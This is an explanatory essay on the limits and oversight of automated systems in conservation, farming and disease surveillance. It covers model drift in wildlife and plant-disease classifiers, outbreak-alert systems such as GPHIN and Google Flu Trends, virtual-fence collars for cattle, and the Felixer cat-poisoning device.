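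An audit's result applies only to the set of outputs it sampled. Snow, a new camera or a software update creates a different set, and the old sample does not directly measure its error rate. Fergus's version 1.3 model was more accurate overall than version 1.2, but its false muntjac labels rose from 91 to 242. Neither an audit of version 1.2 nor a comparison of the two models' averages would have revealed that increase.

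A model's confidence scores take no extra work to collect, and a sharp fall in them is a useful warning. When the acoustic index team used a classifier in Zimbabwe, its median confidence dropped from 0.82 to 0.19, which was a good reason to stop and check. High confidence is much weaker evidence that a model works, because the score comes from the same network that may have learned the wrong cue. A network that has learned to associate the log with deer can confidently label every animal beside the log a deer.

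Some models also lack a label for the right answer. Fergus's classifier has no "empty" label, so when the detector mistakes a bush for an animal, the classifier has to name a species. Both versions put animal labels on the same 848 of the 2,857 pictures that people had labelled empty, though a few of the 848 did contain animals. Jeon and colleagues found that a model's average confidence at a camera was only moderately related to its accuracy, with many exceptions. When they used confidence to decide whether a model needed updating, they did about as well as guessing.

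### Have large pretrained models solved the problem?

The argument for large pretrained models is that their training data covers so many backgrounds, cameras and species that a new site is less likely to differ much from it. *Rethinking Plant Disease Diagnosis* (2025) argues that newer image models transfer to field photographs better than conventional networks do, and that models matching pictures to text are a practical way to diagnose diseases in varied conditions.

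There is good evidence on part of this question. MegaDetector finds nearly all the animals at sites it has never seen. When both models were trained only on laboratory leaves, Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored almost six times as high as ResNet-50 on field photographs. DeepFaune-UK's average F1 fell from about 99 at its training sites to about 85 on the MammalWeb pictures, whereas accuracy fell from 95.6% to 68.7% at new sites in an earlier study that Fergus cites. F1 and accuracy are different measures, so these two drops are only roughly comparable.

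But a score of 24.6 is still useless to a farmer, and pretraining has brought only modest gains on PlantDoc. *A100* (2026), a model pretrained on agricultural images, scored 99.96% on PlantVillage and 64.89% on PlantDoc. A version pretrained on general images scored 60.59% on PlantDoc. General assistants did no better without extra training. In *BananaVLM* (2026), the best of five Gemini models identified 42% of banana diseases in one set of pictures, and none identified more than 24% in a set from elsewhere. In *Thinking Like a Botanist* (2026), Gemini 3 Flash, the best model tested, scored 0.444 out of 1 for identifying plant diseases. Newer models may do better, though the Gemini models in the banana test did not improve steadily across generations.

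The evidence suggests that pretraining has largely solved the problem of finding animals in pictures, but not the problems of naming rare species or diagnosing leaves. It has also made failures harder to predict. Users soon abandon a model that fails everywhere, but if it works at 161 cameras and struggles at 162 others, they may keep trusting it at all of them.

A fair test would compare a large pretrained model with a conventional network at 60 farms or forests, chosen at random from the places where people want to use such models. The researchers would freeze both models before collecting a full year of pictures, so that none of the pictures could be in the training data. Experts would label the pictures without seeing the models' answers and would look especially hard for rare species and diseases. Users would agree in advance on the lowest acceptable score at any one site.

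If the pretrained model passed at all 60 sites, the same calculation as for the 300 pictures would suggest that it would probably fail at fewer than 5% of similar sites. Occasional audits might then be enough. If it failed at a dozen sites and its confidence scores did not predict the failures, every new site would still need its own sample.

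## Outbreak warnings: when to wait for a person to confirm

A real outbreak keeps growing while people check the warning. Health officials, vets and plant inspectors therefore have to decide how sure they must be before they act, which depends on how fast the disease spreads and what action they would take.

### From a news story to an alert

Some surveillance data arrive as regular counts, such as positive laboratory tests, clinic visits for fever or moths in a trap. A simple program compares the latest count with earlier weeks and raises an alert if it is unusually high. One common rule sets the limit at the average plus three standard deviations. The standard deviation measures how much the counts normally vary. If a clinic saw 10, 12 and 14 patients with fever in three earlier weeks, the average is 12 and the standard deviation is 2, so the limit is 18 and 19 patients this week would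 trigger an alert.

News stories, social-media posts, doctors' notes and farmers' photographs need more work. Canada's Global Public Health Intelligence Network (GPHIN), a government team, has searched the world's news for outbreaks since the late 1990s, and for animal diseases and food hazards since 2002. *Global Public Health Intelligence Network (GPHIN) Independent Review Panel Final Report* (2021) describes how it works. The software collects about 7,000 articles a day, removes duplicates, sorts and translates the rest, and scores them for relevance. This eliminates about half. Analysts go through the remaining 3,500, add 1,000 to 1,500 to a database, and choose the most important for a daily report to Canadian officials. If an event looks serious, they can email subscribers in Canada and abroad an alert with a link to the article.

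The team had 11 analysts in early 2021, according to the panel's *Interim report for the review of the Global Public Health Intelligence Network* (2021). Even if all of them worked eight hours on the same day, they would have only about 90 seconds for each article. At this stage they can judge whether a story is worth following, but seldom whether it is true. To find that out, someone usually has to phone a hospital, examine an animal or wait for a laboratory result.

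Other systems divide the work differently. Experts at ProMED, a volunteer-led network, find and review reports without algorithms. HealthMap, at Boston Children's Hospital, collects and classifies reports automatically. PADI-web, a French system, searches the news for animal diseases, and the European Food Safety Authority uses an automated news monitor to look for new plant pests.

### What a six-day wait costs

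If cases double every T days, a delay of d days multiplies them by

2^(d/T).

An outbreak that doubles every three days quadruples during a six-day wait for a laboratory result. The table shows how many times larger an outbreak becomes during waits of different lengths.

| Wait | Doubling every 3 days | Doubling every 10 days | Doubling every 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 1.005 | 1.001 | 1.000 |
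| 1 day | 1.26 | 1.07 | 1.02 |
| 6 days | 4.0 | 1.5 | 1.15 |
| 14 days | 25 | 2.6 | 1.4 |

A doubling time of three days is realistic for a fast epidemic. Canada's confirmed COVID-19 cases rose from 138 on 12 March 2020 to 401 four days later, according to the Office of the Auditor General of Canada (2021). That is a doubling time of about 2.6 days, although wider testing may explain some of the increase. If a crop pest takes a month to double, inspectors have far more time to send a specimen to a specialist.

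Acting before confirmation is worthwhile if

chance the warning is true × harm from waiting > chance it is false × cost of a false alarm.

Suppose that five poultry farms have bird flu, each infected farm costs €200,000, and the number of infected farms doubles every three days. After six days, 20 farms are infected, and the extra 15 have cost €3 million. A temporary ban on moving birds that costs €300,000 is worth ordering if the warning has more than a 9% chance of being true. A mass cull followed by a long export ban might cost €30 million, and would be worth ordering only if that chance were above 91%. These costs are invented, and the calculation assumes that either measure stops the spread completely. Even so, officials can reasonably ban movements on weak evidence and wait for the laboratory result before ordering a cull.

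### When the warning is wrong

In May 2011, during an outbreak of *E. coli* that killed about 50 people, mostly in Germany, Hamburg's health authority named Spanish cucumbers as a source. Its laboratory had found dangerous *E. coli* on them, but further tests showed five days later that the strain was different. Investigators eventually traced the outbreak to sprouted seeds. By then shoppers across Europe had stopped buying Spanish vegetables, and exporters put their losses at about €200 million a week. People made this mistake without using an algorithm. The warning may have been defensible, since if the cucumbers had been responsible, more people could have died while the authority waited five days for the further tests.

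Culling is harder to defend on weak evidence because it is irreversible. In 2009 Egypt ordered the slaughter of its roughly 300,000 pigs because of swine flu, although the virus was spreading between people and Egypt had not yet confirmed a case.

Accurate warnings can also cost the reporting country export income. In July 2025, two days after it started to reopen its border to Mexican cattle, the United States closed it again because Mexico had reported a new case of New World screwworm, a fly whose maggots eat living flesh. A country that expects such a response has a reason not to report cases, and the GPHIN Independent Review Panel lists fear of economic or political repercussions among the causes of late reporting.

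False alarms also tire the people who receive them, as mastitis lists do on dairy farms. Prompt corrections might help. When a Canadian alert proved false, the daily report would probably say so, but subscribers abroad did not receive that report. The GPHIN Independent Review Panel found that these subscribers had to look up the outcome themselves.

### How Google Flu Trends drifted

In 2008, Google launched Flu Trends, which used internet searches to estimate how many Americans were seeing a doctor with a flu-like illness. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) already counted these visits, but its figures typically came two weeks late.

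*The Parable of Google Flu* (Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues, 2014) traces the model's errors to how Google's engineers chose its search terms. They looked through 50 million terms for the ones that best matched just 1,152 CDC data points. With so many candidates, some terms will match by chance or because they follow the same seasonal pattern. Searches about high-school basketball, for example, rise in winter, as flu does. The engineers removed such terms by hand, but the model still missed the 2009 swine flu pandemic, which began outside the usual season.

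Google updated the model that year and then left it largely alone until October 2013. From August 2011 its estimates were too high in 100 out of 108 weeks, and in early 2013 they were more than double the CDC's. Many people blamed news coverage that had frightened healthy people into searching for flu, but Lazer and colleagues think Google's own changes to its search engine were a likelier cause. The company began suggesting related searches in 2011 and showing possible diagnoses for searches on symptoms such as "fever" in 2012. Both changes could cause distribution shift by producing more flu searches without any more flu.

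Someone could have corrected Google Flu Trends, because the CDC published the correct figures a few weeks later and one week's error helped to predict the next. In the period that Lazer and colleagues tested, Flu Trends had an average error of 0.486, compared with 0.311 for a forecast from older CDC figures alone and 0.232 for a combination of the two, adjusted for recent mistakes. The searches were useful, but only when someone kept checking them against doctors' records. Google closed the public site in 2015, according to AP's *Can AI flag disease outbreaks faster than humans?* (2020).

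People can correct a seasonal flu model against the CDC's weekly counts. A new disease has no official counts, so they have to check individual signals instead.

### Canada's missing alerts

Canada's Global Public Health Intelligence Network (GPHIN) almost stopped sending alerts in 2019, although its software kept finding possible outbreaks. It had issued between 21 and 61 alerts a year from 2015 to 2018, but it issued only one in 2019, about an Ebola-like illness in Uganda. The Office of the Auditor General of Canada found that the Public Health Agency of Canada, which runs the network, began requiring senior management to approve alerts in 2018. The agency did not tell subscribers about the new rule, so the 520 or so abroad could easily have thought there was little to report.

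Some senior managers had worried that other countries would read an alert as the official position of the Canadian government. Some who oversaw the network could not explain what alerts were for. The GPHIN Independent Review Panel found no written record of who had asked for the change or why. It learned of three alerts that analysts had recommended but managers had not issued. In one case, new information cast doubt on the signal while the alert was waiting for approval. In another, local health authorities had already reported the event. A director general stopped the third without giving a reason.

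The first of those cases supports review, since the wait prevented a doubtful alert. But three blocked alerts can't account for a fall from dozens a year to one. Analysts may have proposed fewer alerts once they expected a refusal.

Officials told the auditors that analysts had not proposed an alert about COVID-19, which would mean that the rule did not block one. They also said that none was needed because other sources had already spread the news. The Auditor General disagreed and told members of parliament that the outbreak met the agency's own criteria for an alert. In testimony published on openparliament.ca, she described an alert as something that makes people stop what they are doing and investigate, which a link in a daily report may not do.

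The missing alert probably caused little delay within Canada. An analyst spotted the news on the evening of 30 December 2019, officials received it in the next morning's report, and by 1 January the agency's president was informing other parts of government. Canada took much longer to treat the virus as a serious threat. The agency's rapid risk assessments rated the impact as low until 16 March, 11 weeks after the first report. A better news filter would not have changed that rating, because the assessment method covered the outbreak at a single moment and did not assess how bad a pandemic could become.

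The network's working hours also caused delays. In early 2021 its analysts had no scheduled shift between midnight on Friday and 2 pm on Sunday. Cases that double every three days grow by 44% in those 38 hours, so a weekend shift could save more time than a faster algorithm.

The agency wrote down its alert procedure in autumn 2020. Analysts now discuss a signal with a senior epidemiologist and then justify the alert to a director in a brief conversation. The GPHIN Independent Review Panel suggested considering whether the network's own manager could approve alerts instead.

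### The first signals of COVID-19

On 30 December 2019 the Wuhan health authority sent hospitals an urgent notice about pneumonia of unknown cause, and the notice leaked online. The table shows what followed. Times given for 30 December are in US Eastern time.

| Date | Event | Found or decided by |
|---|---|---|
| 30 December, about 7 pm | ProMED's deputy editor, Marjorie Pollack, starts to investigate a message from a contact | People |
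| 30 December, 10:30 pm | A GPHIN analyst spots news of the outbreak | Software and an analyst |
| 30 December, 11:12 pm | HealthMap sends a public alert | Software |
| 30 December, about 11:40 pm | ProMED publishes a fuller report | People |
| 31 December | The World Health Organization (WHO) picks up ProMED's report and a statement from Wuhan | Software and staff |
| 1 January | WHO asks China for information | Officials |
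| 3 January | China replies | Officials |
| 22–23 January | WHO's emergency committee cannot agree | Outside experts |
| 30 January | WHO declares an international emergency | Its director-general |

AP reports that HealthMap sent its alert about half an hour before ProMED. But Pollack had already been working on the story for four hours by then, so ProMED's human network had the information first and used the extra time before publishing to gather evidence. ProMED's *Undiagnosed pneumonia* (2019) described how a Chinese business reporter had called Wuhan's official health hotline and learned that the leaked notice was genuine. At a three-day doubling time, cases would have grown by about 4% during Pollack's four and a half hours of work.

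HealthMap rated the event only 3 out of 5 for seriousness, and its researchers took days to recognise its importance. Unknown diseases are difficult to detect with software that searches for the names of known ones. *Monitoring online media reports for the early detection of unknown diseases* compared ProMED, HealthMap and PADI-web, and found that ProMED detected the event first, one day before the official notification.

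The automated systems also depended on the human one, ProMED. HealthMap uses ProMED's posts as a source, and WHO's software found the outbreak through a report posted on ProMED. WHO's headquarters then told its China office to ask the government to verify the report, according to the Congressional Research Service's *COVID-19 and China*. BlueDot, a Canadian company whose software often gets credit for the first warning, was no faster. The GPHIN panel dates its detection to 30 December, and the Hoover Institution's *National Security Task Force May 2021 Report* (2021) dates its alert to 31 December.

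These systems could detect outbreaks only from published information. GPHIN's analysts later searched data from the previous months and found no earlier sign of the outbreak. The Wuhan doctor Li Wenliang warned former classmates in an online group on 30 December, and local authorities summoned him for questioning within hours.

The longest delays came after the warnings. WHO's timeline (2020) shows a month between the first alerts and the declaration of an emergency. On 23 January the committee's members were evenly split, partly because they had little information and could only answer yes or no. Health Policy Watch's *Sweeping Report on COVID Pandemic* (2021) reports that an independent panel later concluded the outbreak had probably met the criteria by 22 January. If cases doubled every three days, they would have grown more than sixfold in the eight days between then and the declaration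 on 30 January. An earlier declaration would not have prevented all of that growth, since countries would still have had to act on it, but the comparison with Pollack's 4% suggests looking for lost time in the period after the warnings.

### Outbreak detection now

WHO's system, Epidemic Intelligence from Open Sources (EIOS), dates from 2017. WHO launched a new version with the European Commission and the German health ministry on 13 October 2025 (WHO, 2025). It adds AI functions, new data sources and a more intuitive multilingual interface, according to the EIOS newsletter (2025). More than 125 countries now use the system, according to WAM's *WHO Pandemic Hub sets ambitious goal to detect new outbreaks* (2026), up from just over 110 at the launch. These counts are not evidence of how early or accurate the warnings are. WHO wants every country to be able, by 2030, to detect and understand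 a new threat within 24 hours.

People still check the outbreak signals that software finds. In Ghana, more than 50 users from the health service, the veterinary service, the environmental agency and other bodies scan the news with EIOS and verify what they find. Including vets helps with diseases such as bird flu, because a vet may see dead chickens before a doctor sees a patient. Boston University's BEACON, a free public service, uses AI to find signals and publishes them only after trained analysts have verified them. It reported more than 1,000 outbreaks in its first year, according to Boston 25 News' *‘Translates into lives saved’* (2026). The article gives neither the number of signals that analysts rejected nor the time they took.

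In 2025 researchers at the University of Maryland School of Medicine described using a language model to look for patients who might have been exposed to bird flu. The model read the notes from 13,494 emergency visits by adults with respiratory symptoms or red eyes, and flagged 76 patients whose notes mentioned possible exposure, such as work on a livestock farm. Staff reviewed those notes and confirmed that 14 patients had recently been near animals that can carry the virus. The whole exercise took only 26 minutes of staff time, so there is little reason to skip the review, which spared 62 people an unnecessary follow-up. The visits had taken place in 2024 and nobody had tested these patients for bird flu, so the study could not show whether the model would have found an infection, or how early.

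*Early Detection Intervals for Evaluating Event-Based Surveillance System* (2026), by researchers at McGill University and WHO, cites earlier evaluations in which systems that scan news and social media detected outbreaks anywhere from one day after official reports to 20 days before them. In another study, such systems detected only 9.2% of seasonal flu outbreaks within a four-week window. A very early alert may also have been about something else, so a long lead over the official report can be misleading.

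The McGill and WHO researchers therefore worked out how quickly an early warning must arrive to be useful. For the Omicron variant of COVID-19, they found a median of 28 days across 117 countries between the first genetic evidence of the variant in a country and the first detectable rise in reported cases. A six-day check would use about a fifth of that time. In low-income countries the median was only 16 days, but some of the difference probably comes from scarce genetic testing, which makes the variant seem to arrive later than it did.

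### Who may order a cull or a quarantine

Software can send an alert, but only officials can declare an outbreak. WHO's director-general declares international health emergencies, after taking advice from a committee of outside experts. Countries must notify WHO of events that could become such an emergency. Since 2007, WHO has also been able to ask a government to verify unofficial reports, such as a ProMED post.

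National authorities control most of the measures that follow an outbreak warning. Canada restricted entry in March 2020 through emergency orders under its Quarantine Act, which requires the government to consider all reasonable alternatives first. The national veterinary authority usually decides how to respond to animal disease. EU rules require it to restrict movements from a farm when it suspects bird flu and to have the birds killed once it confirms the disease. The US aims to kill an infected flock within 24 hours of a presumptive positive test, before the national laboratory has confirmed the result. Plant health authorities can also order growers to destroy infested crops.

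There are good reasons to leave cull and quarantine orders to officials, even if a model becomes more accurate than they are. A cull destroys somebody's property and a quarantine confines people who may be healthy, so those affected need someone to appeal to and, often, compensation. Officials must also predict how people will respond. Farmers who expect an unfair cull may hide sick animals or sell them quickly, which would spread the disease. A model trained on news reports and test results lacks most of the information needed to make these judgments.

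The argument is much weaker for warnings. An alert doesn't take anyone's property, and officials who fear a trade ban or embarrassment have reasons to delay it, as the events in Wuhan and Ottawa suggest in very different ways. The authority that orders quarantines should therefore not be able to block a warning that an analyst considers credible and labels as unconfirmed. A committee that reviewed the international rules after COVID-19 moved in this direction by recommending that WHO share unverified public information about a significant risk if a government doesn't respond to its questions, according to Devex's *Could a mid alert system work for health emergencies* (2021). The committee's chair was unsure whether an intermediate level of alert would lead countries to act sooner.

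### Is the check worth the delay?

The histories of COVID-19 and Flu Trends don't show how much checking a signal needs, because nobody knows what would have happened with more or less checking. They are also famous cases, and few records exist of the thousands of signals that came to nothing. A prospective comparison could provide the missing evidence.

Researchers could run the same software in 200 districts. Half the districts, chosen at random, would receive each signal as soon as its score passed a threshold, and the other half would receive it after an analyst had checked it. Local vets, doctors and plant inspectors would investigate in both groups, but nobody could order a cull or quarantine on a signal alone. The researchers would record when the software produced each signal, when the analyst decided, when the local team arrived and what the laboratory found. They would also investigate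 a random sample of the signals that analysts rejected, because a mistaken rejection can do more harm than a slow approval.

Verification would be worth its delay if

false alarms removed × cost of each > harm from the delay + harm from true signals rejected.

If an analyst takes six hours to check a signal, a fast outbreak grows by about 6%, and a modest reduction in wasted visits might justify that delay. Waiting six days for a laboratory result would have to prevent far more expensive mistakes to be justified. The trial should last at least a year, because sending signals unverified may look best in the first few months, while local teams still investigate every one. If those teams later begin to ignore signals, as many dairy farmers do, the districts with analysts could respond sooner despite the extra step.

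The time to a first visit would be fairly easy to compare, but outbreak size would be much harder because one large epidemic could outweigh a hundred small ones. The trial might need several years or several countries to show a difference in size.

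## When the machine acts on animals: virtual fences and automatic pest control

Some machines act on animals directly, whereas an outbreak warning harms no animal until an official acts on it. A virtual-fencing collar can give a cow an electric pulse seconds after she reaches an invisible line. An Australian device called the Felixer sprays poison onto passing cats. Nobody approves each pulse or spray, so people have to decide beforehand what error rate is acceptable and how much harm a mistake may cause.

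Virtual-fence collars are already common. The Norwegian company Nofence has sold more than 200,000, according to AgTechNavigator's *Nofence pushes back on welfare concerns as it tops 200,000 collars*. Halter, a rival system, is used on about 200,000 cattle in New Zealand and 20,000 in Tasmania (Rural News Group, 2026).

### From a line on a map to a pulse

The farmer draws a boundary on a map in a phone app, which sends it to the collars. Each collar works out its position from satellite signals. *Effects of virtual fencing on behavior, cortisol concentrations, feed intake* (de Bruijn, Burgers and colleagues, 2025), which reports a Dutch trial, describes what a Nofence collar does next. When a cow comes within a metre of the line, the collar plays a tone that rises through 15 pitches. If she keeps going, she gets a one-second electric pulse of 0.2 joules. After three pulses in a row, the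 collar stops giving tones and pulses and the system lists her as escaped, though the farmer can still follow her on the map. Once she walks back inside, the collar works as before.

The collar stores the boundary, so the fence keeps working when the phone network fails. But the farmer stops receiving the cow's position, according to the *Opinion on the welfare implications of using virtual fencing systems* (2022) from the Animal Welfare Committee, which advises the British governments. The collar can therefore keep giving pulses while nobody can track the cow.

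Satellite position readings also drift. Users told the committee that a boundary could shift by a couple of metres or more, which is further than Nofence's one-metre warning zone. A cow lying still near the line could then hear the tone and feel a pulse. The committee therefore advises farmers to keep water, shade and shelter well away from the boundary.

The limit on repeated pulses differs greatly between brands. The table uses the manufacturers' descriptions from 2022 and 2023, most of them collected in Fisher and Cornish's (2022) report for the Australian government, *Independent scientific literature review on animal welfare considerations for virtual fencing*.

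| System | When the pulses stop |
|---|---|
| Nofence | After three in a row, until the animal returns |
| eShepherd | After a set number in a set time, for example 10 in five minutes; also if the animal is running |
| Halter | When the cow fails to respond, with pauses adjusted to her earlier behaviour |
| Vence | For three minutes after 20 pulses in 100 seconds; after 80 in total, until the user steps in |

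So a cow trapped against a fallen tree might get three pulses from one make and 80 from another. Fisher and Cornish found no specific evidence for the limit of about five pulses that most research trials used. Researchers seem to have assumed that an animal that ignores four or five pulses will also ignore the next.

A virtual fence collar mostly follows fixed rules rather than using machine learning. It compares the cow's position with a boundary, counts the electric pulses it gives and stops at a set number. The cow learns to connect the warning tone with the pulse. Halter's collars adapt more to each cow, starting at a low pulse energy and raising it if she ignores the cues. Halter's *Addendum to the independent scientific literature review on animal welfare considerations* (2023) does not specify whether a trained model or a simple rule makes these adjustments. An inspector can check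 a fixed limit by reading the specification, but checking an adaptive one requires records from many cows.

### What the training costs a cow

A cow can't know what the tone means until a pulse has followed it. In one experiment that Fisher and Cornish review, steers needed between one and six pulses, 2.5 on average, before they began to respond to the sound alone. Cattle seem to learn an ordinary electric fence with fewer shocks, probably because they can see it. When researchers put 19 cattle with no experience of electric fences behind one, none got more than three shocks and nearly half got none.

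Pulses become much rarer after training. In another of the reviewed studies, 12 Angus cows wore Nofence collars for several months. During the first two weeks, each cow received an average of 3.6 warnings and 0.6 pulses a day. Over the next eight and a half weeks, these figures fell to 0.6 warnings and 0.02 pulses a day, or roughly one pulse per cow every eight weeks. The share of warnings that ended without a pulse rose from 83% in the first period to 97% in the second.

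Nofence reports that sound alone resolves more than 96% of boundary contacts, based on over 20 million days of grazing. The small Angus study makes this believable for trained cattle, but the percentage doesn't show how many pulses are given or how unevenly the warnings are distributed. If each animal met the boundary 0.6 times a day, 20 million days would include 12 million contacts, and a 4% failure rate would mean 480,000 pulses. According to the Animal Welfare Committee, two or three animals in a group often receive 30% to 50% of the day's warnings. Some are bold cows that graze right up to the boundary, and others are slow learners or low-ranking cows that the herd has pushed into it.

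The best direct comparison of stress is a Dutch trial in which De Bruijn and colleagues divided 64 dairy cows into four groups. Two groups grazed behind virtual fences and two behind electric wire, wearing dummy collars of similar weight. After four days of training and four weeks of grazing, the researchers found no difference in behaviour, feed intake, milk yield or the stress hormone cortisol, which they measured in milk and hair. Cows whose virtual boundary moved every day learned better than those whose boundary moved weekly, although the researchers had expected daily moves to confuse them. All the cows spent their nights in a barn, so the trial is weaker evidence about cattle that live behind a virtual fence around the clock.

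Other results are less clear. The Animal Welfare Committee cites a trial in which dairy cows behind a virtual fence grazed less and had more cortisol in their milk. De Bruijn and colleagues cite what appears to be the same trial as showing no effect, so neither side should rely on it. Some studies have found that virtually fenced cattle spend less time lying down, according to RSPCA Australia's *What are virtual fencing and virtual herding*, while other small studies found no difference.

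Averages can't settle the matter, because a group of 16 cows may have normal cortisol on average while one of them is badly frightened. In *The behavioral response of dairy cows to different shock energies*, Verdon (2026) looked at individual reactions. She randomly gave 40 Tasmanian cows Halter collars set to 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 or 0.45 joules and watched each group of eight for two hours, without knowing which cow had which setting. The cows received 285 pulses, about seven each. That is a lot, but Verdon had put the virtual fence across fresh grass to tempt them.

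In 84% of cases the cow only stopped or walked away at a normal pace. Stronger pulses did not produce stronger reactions, though with only ten cows at each setting, the trial could have missed a modest effect. Individual temperament mattered more, with differences between cows accounting for 46% of the variation. Two cows reacted far more violently than the rest, and one of them was on the lowest setting, so a legal cap on energy would not have protected her.

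The range Verdon tested shows how quickly the product changes. In 2023 Halter told the Australian government that its pulse never exceeded 0.18 joules. By March 2026, according to company figures reported by Verdon, most cows needed less than 0.2 joules but a small proportion needed up to 0.45. The earlier Tasmanian research that found no rise in cortisol with Halter collars used the old maximum.

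### Animals that don't learn

In one experiment with 12 heifers, two were still getting an electric pulse after every warning on the third day. Sheep have done worse. Norwegian researchers tested 24 ewes one at a time. Only nine learned to respond to the warning sound, and the researchers withdrew five after severe reactions such as uncontrolled running. Being alone may have frightened the ewes as much as the pulses did. In a later experiment, ewes kept walking through the pulses to follow their lambs, and the researchers stopped early to spare them further pulses.

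A ewe following her lamb may understand the collar's warning and go anyway. Neither training nor a stronger electric pulse will help her. A cut-off limits how much she suffers, but someone still has to notice, remove the collar and put her behind a wire fence. The Animal Welfare Committee recommends that any animal that consistently fails to respond be moved to another kind of containment.

The committee wants research into a gentler alternative to the collar's electric pulse. So far, reward-based training and unpleasant sounds without a shock both appear ineffective, according to *Some attributes of pasture-based systems as they relate to dairy cow welfare*. For now, the practical choice for most grazing cattle is between a pulse from a collar and a shock from a fence wire.

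### Why New South Wales keeps the farmer away from the pulse

New South Wales legalised virtual fencing for cattle on 12 December 2025. The NSW Department of Primary Industries and Regional Development's *Prevention of Cruelty to Animals Amendment (Virtual Fencing) Regulation* requires the supplier to train the user, who must be on the same property as the cattle when the device is activated. The user must also be satisfied that someone will monitor the device and can have it deactivated or removed if it malfunctions or distresses the animal. Users may move the boundaries but may not deliver a pulse directly, and the state does not permit devices that would let them.

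Most rules on human oversight try to bring a person closer to the harmful act, but a virtual fence leaves the pulse to the collar because of how cattle learn. A pulse teaches a cow something only if it always follows the warning and she can always avoid it by turning round. In a study of sheep, animals that could predict and control the pulses had no significantly higher cortisol than animals that heard only the sound. The collar is more consistent than a tired farmer with a button, who might press it late, forget the warning, or press it in anger.

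The collar is much worse at detecting why a cow has not turned. It registers that she is still moving the wrong way or standing still, but a person has to go and look to find out whether somebody has shut a gate behind her, she has injured a leg or her calf is on the other side. The New South Wales rule therefore lets the machine control the timing, but leaves people to set the boundary beforehand and rescue animals afterwards.

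It does the second half of this less firmly. A user who is on the property at activation may be many kilometres from the cattle, and the department's factsheet doesn't specify a distance or response time for whoever monitors them later. The ban on direct pulses also has a gap. As the Animal Welfare Committee noticed in the British systems, a user can still cause a pulse by moving the virtual fence line onto a resting cow.

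New South Wales lets users drive a whole herd with virtual fence cues, but not separate individuals. A cow being herded has to learn what vibration means as well as sound, and she has to keep walking. In one study that RSPCA Australia cites, 70% of the shocks during training came during herding, which presumably took far less time than containment. The Animal Welfare Committee would allow a rear boundary to follow cattle that have already left an area, but never to push them.

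Other conditions should make mistakes easier to find. Under the NSW Government's *Prevention of Cruelty to Animals Regulation (Virtual Fencing) Amendment 2025*, the system may pause a collar, for example when the collar loses its connection, and a more serious "stoppage" lasts until the user intervenes. A virtual fence may not replace the physical fence around the property, so a cow that crosses the virtual boundary should not end up on a road. Suppliers should keep welfare data for at least three years, and the state will evaluate the rule after two years. If the evaluators get those data, they can count the animals that reached the pulse limit and measure how long each waited for help, which no published trial has done on a large scale.

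### Where regulators and charities disagree

Britain has relied on general animal-welfare law. The government still referred to the Animal Welfare Committee's October 2022 opinion in September 2025, when the minister Eagle (2025) said in a parliamentary answer, *Livestock*, that officials planned to revise the cattle welfare code to take account of it. The committee agrees with New South Wales that no user should be able to give an intentional shock. It also wants manufacturers to publish their pulse settings, which only one did at the time, and to let users lower the maximum but not raise it. It says users should be able to switch off the collars remotely in an emergency. It would exclude calves under six months and would not allow remote monitoring to replace regular inspection in person.

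The separate RSPCA charities in Australia and Britain have reached different conclusions about virtual fencing. RSPCA Australia's *RSPCA Policy B7 Virtual fencing collars* (2026) favours methods that don't rely on unpleasant stimuli, but accepts virtual fencing under conditions that include extensive welfare research, effective safeguards and properly funded enforcement. Its more detailed guidance opposes using the collars for herding, on cows with calves, or on any species other than cattle until there is better evidence. In Britain, RSPCA Assured's *Updated RSPCA welfare standards for dairy cattle* (2026) bans the collars on the dairy farms it certifies from 20 April 2026. Agriland reports that one reason for the ban is that a virtual fence doesn't keep dogs out.

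The two organisations' different roles may partly explain why they disagree. RSPCA Australia is advising on a technology that nearly every state already permits, whereas a certification scheme promises higher welfare and can refuse to allow it. Nofence replies that the British standards encourage farmers to plan pasture rotation but reject a tool that makes frequent rotation practical. That is a reasonable point about managing pasture, but it doesn't address the objection to the shock.

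Sweden's Board of Agriculture prohibited virtual fencing in 2018 because of concerns about animals' long-term welfare. In October 2025, Sweden announced that it would allow the collars on cattle and sheep from 2026, and Denmark planned to allow them on cattle (Min, *Sweden and Denmark will soon legalise virtual fencing*). Nofence began selling in Sweden in January 2026.

The Danish plan fits the evidence better. Trials support static or slowly moving fences for trained adult cattle, provided someone deals with the few that fail to learn. The published results for sheep are much weaker, especially for ewes with lambs. The rules will also need regular revision. Several states drew on Australia's national guide to virtual fencing, but the Department of Agriculture's *Virtual fencing technology* says that officials last revised the guide in March 2026 and plan no further work on it.

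### The Felixer

A mistake by an automatic poisoning device may kill an animal, which is worse than the momentary pain a cow feels from a mistaken pulse. Cats, which European settlers brought to Australia, have helped drive many of its native mammals to extinction. Cats are hard to poison with baits because they prefer live prey. The ecologist John Read developed the Felixer, a solar-powered box that stands beside a track, to exploit their habit of grooming. Laser sensors measure the shape, height and movement of whatever walks past, and if these match a cat or a fox, the device squirts a gel containing the poison 1080 onto the animal's fur. A cat licks off the gel and dies. The original version identified its targets using programmed rules, not a model trained on pictures.

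Read tested it with Katherine Moseby and Hugh McGregor in a 2,600-hectare fenced reserve in South Australia, and the results were published in 2020. Twenty Felixers ran for six weeks. They fired 33 times, always at cats, and killed an estimated two thirds, or slightly fewer, of the cats in the reserve. Other animals, people and vehicles passed the devices 1,024 times without setting one off. The animals included bilbies and bettongs, small marsupials that the reserve exists to protect.

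These results are impressive, although one of the researchers invented the device. By the arithmetic used for tractors and wildlife photographs, no errors in 1,024 passes means the true error rate was probably below 0.3%. That limit applies to the mix of traffic on those tracks. Trucks are easy to tell from cats, and the same bettong may have passed many times. Quolls, native predators about the size of a cat, would be a much harder test.

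The Felixer also cannot distinguish the feral cats that managers want to kill from a nearby farm's pet cat. Better sensors would not solve this, because the animals have the same shape. In Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's terms, the device tracks only part of the reason for killing. Someone has to account for whether a cat is feral by placing the device far enough from houses.

People therefore supervise the Felixer mostly before it fires. Approving each shot is impractical because a cat walks past in a second or two and many sites have no phone signal. Instead, people choose the site and can first run the device in a mode that takes photographs without releasing poison, to see which animals it would have sprayed. They can also check the photographs after it fires, but by then any mistake has probably had its full effect. Conservation groups and public agencies have used Felixers at sites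 around Australia, where handling 1080 requires authorisation.

### Robots against starfish

The crown-of-thorns starfish is native to the Great Barrier Reef, but during outbreaks it eats coral faster than the coral can grow. Divers control it by injecting each starfish by hand, which is slow on such a large reef. In 2015 engineers at Queensland University of Technology built COTSbot, an underwater robot that used a trained image model to find starfish and an arm to inject them with bile salts. A smaller successor, RangerBot, followed in 2018.

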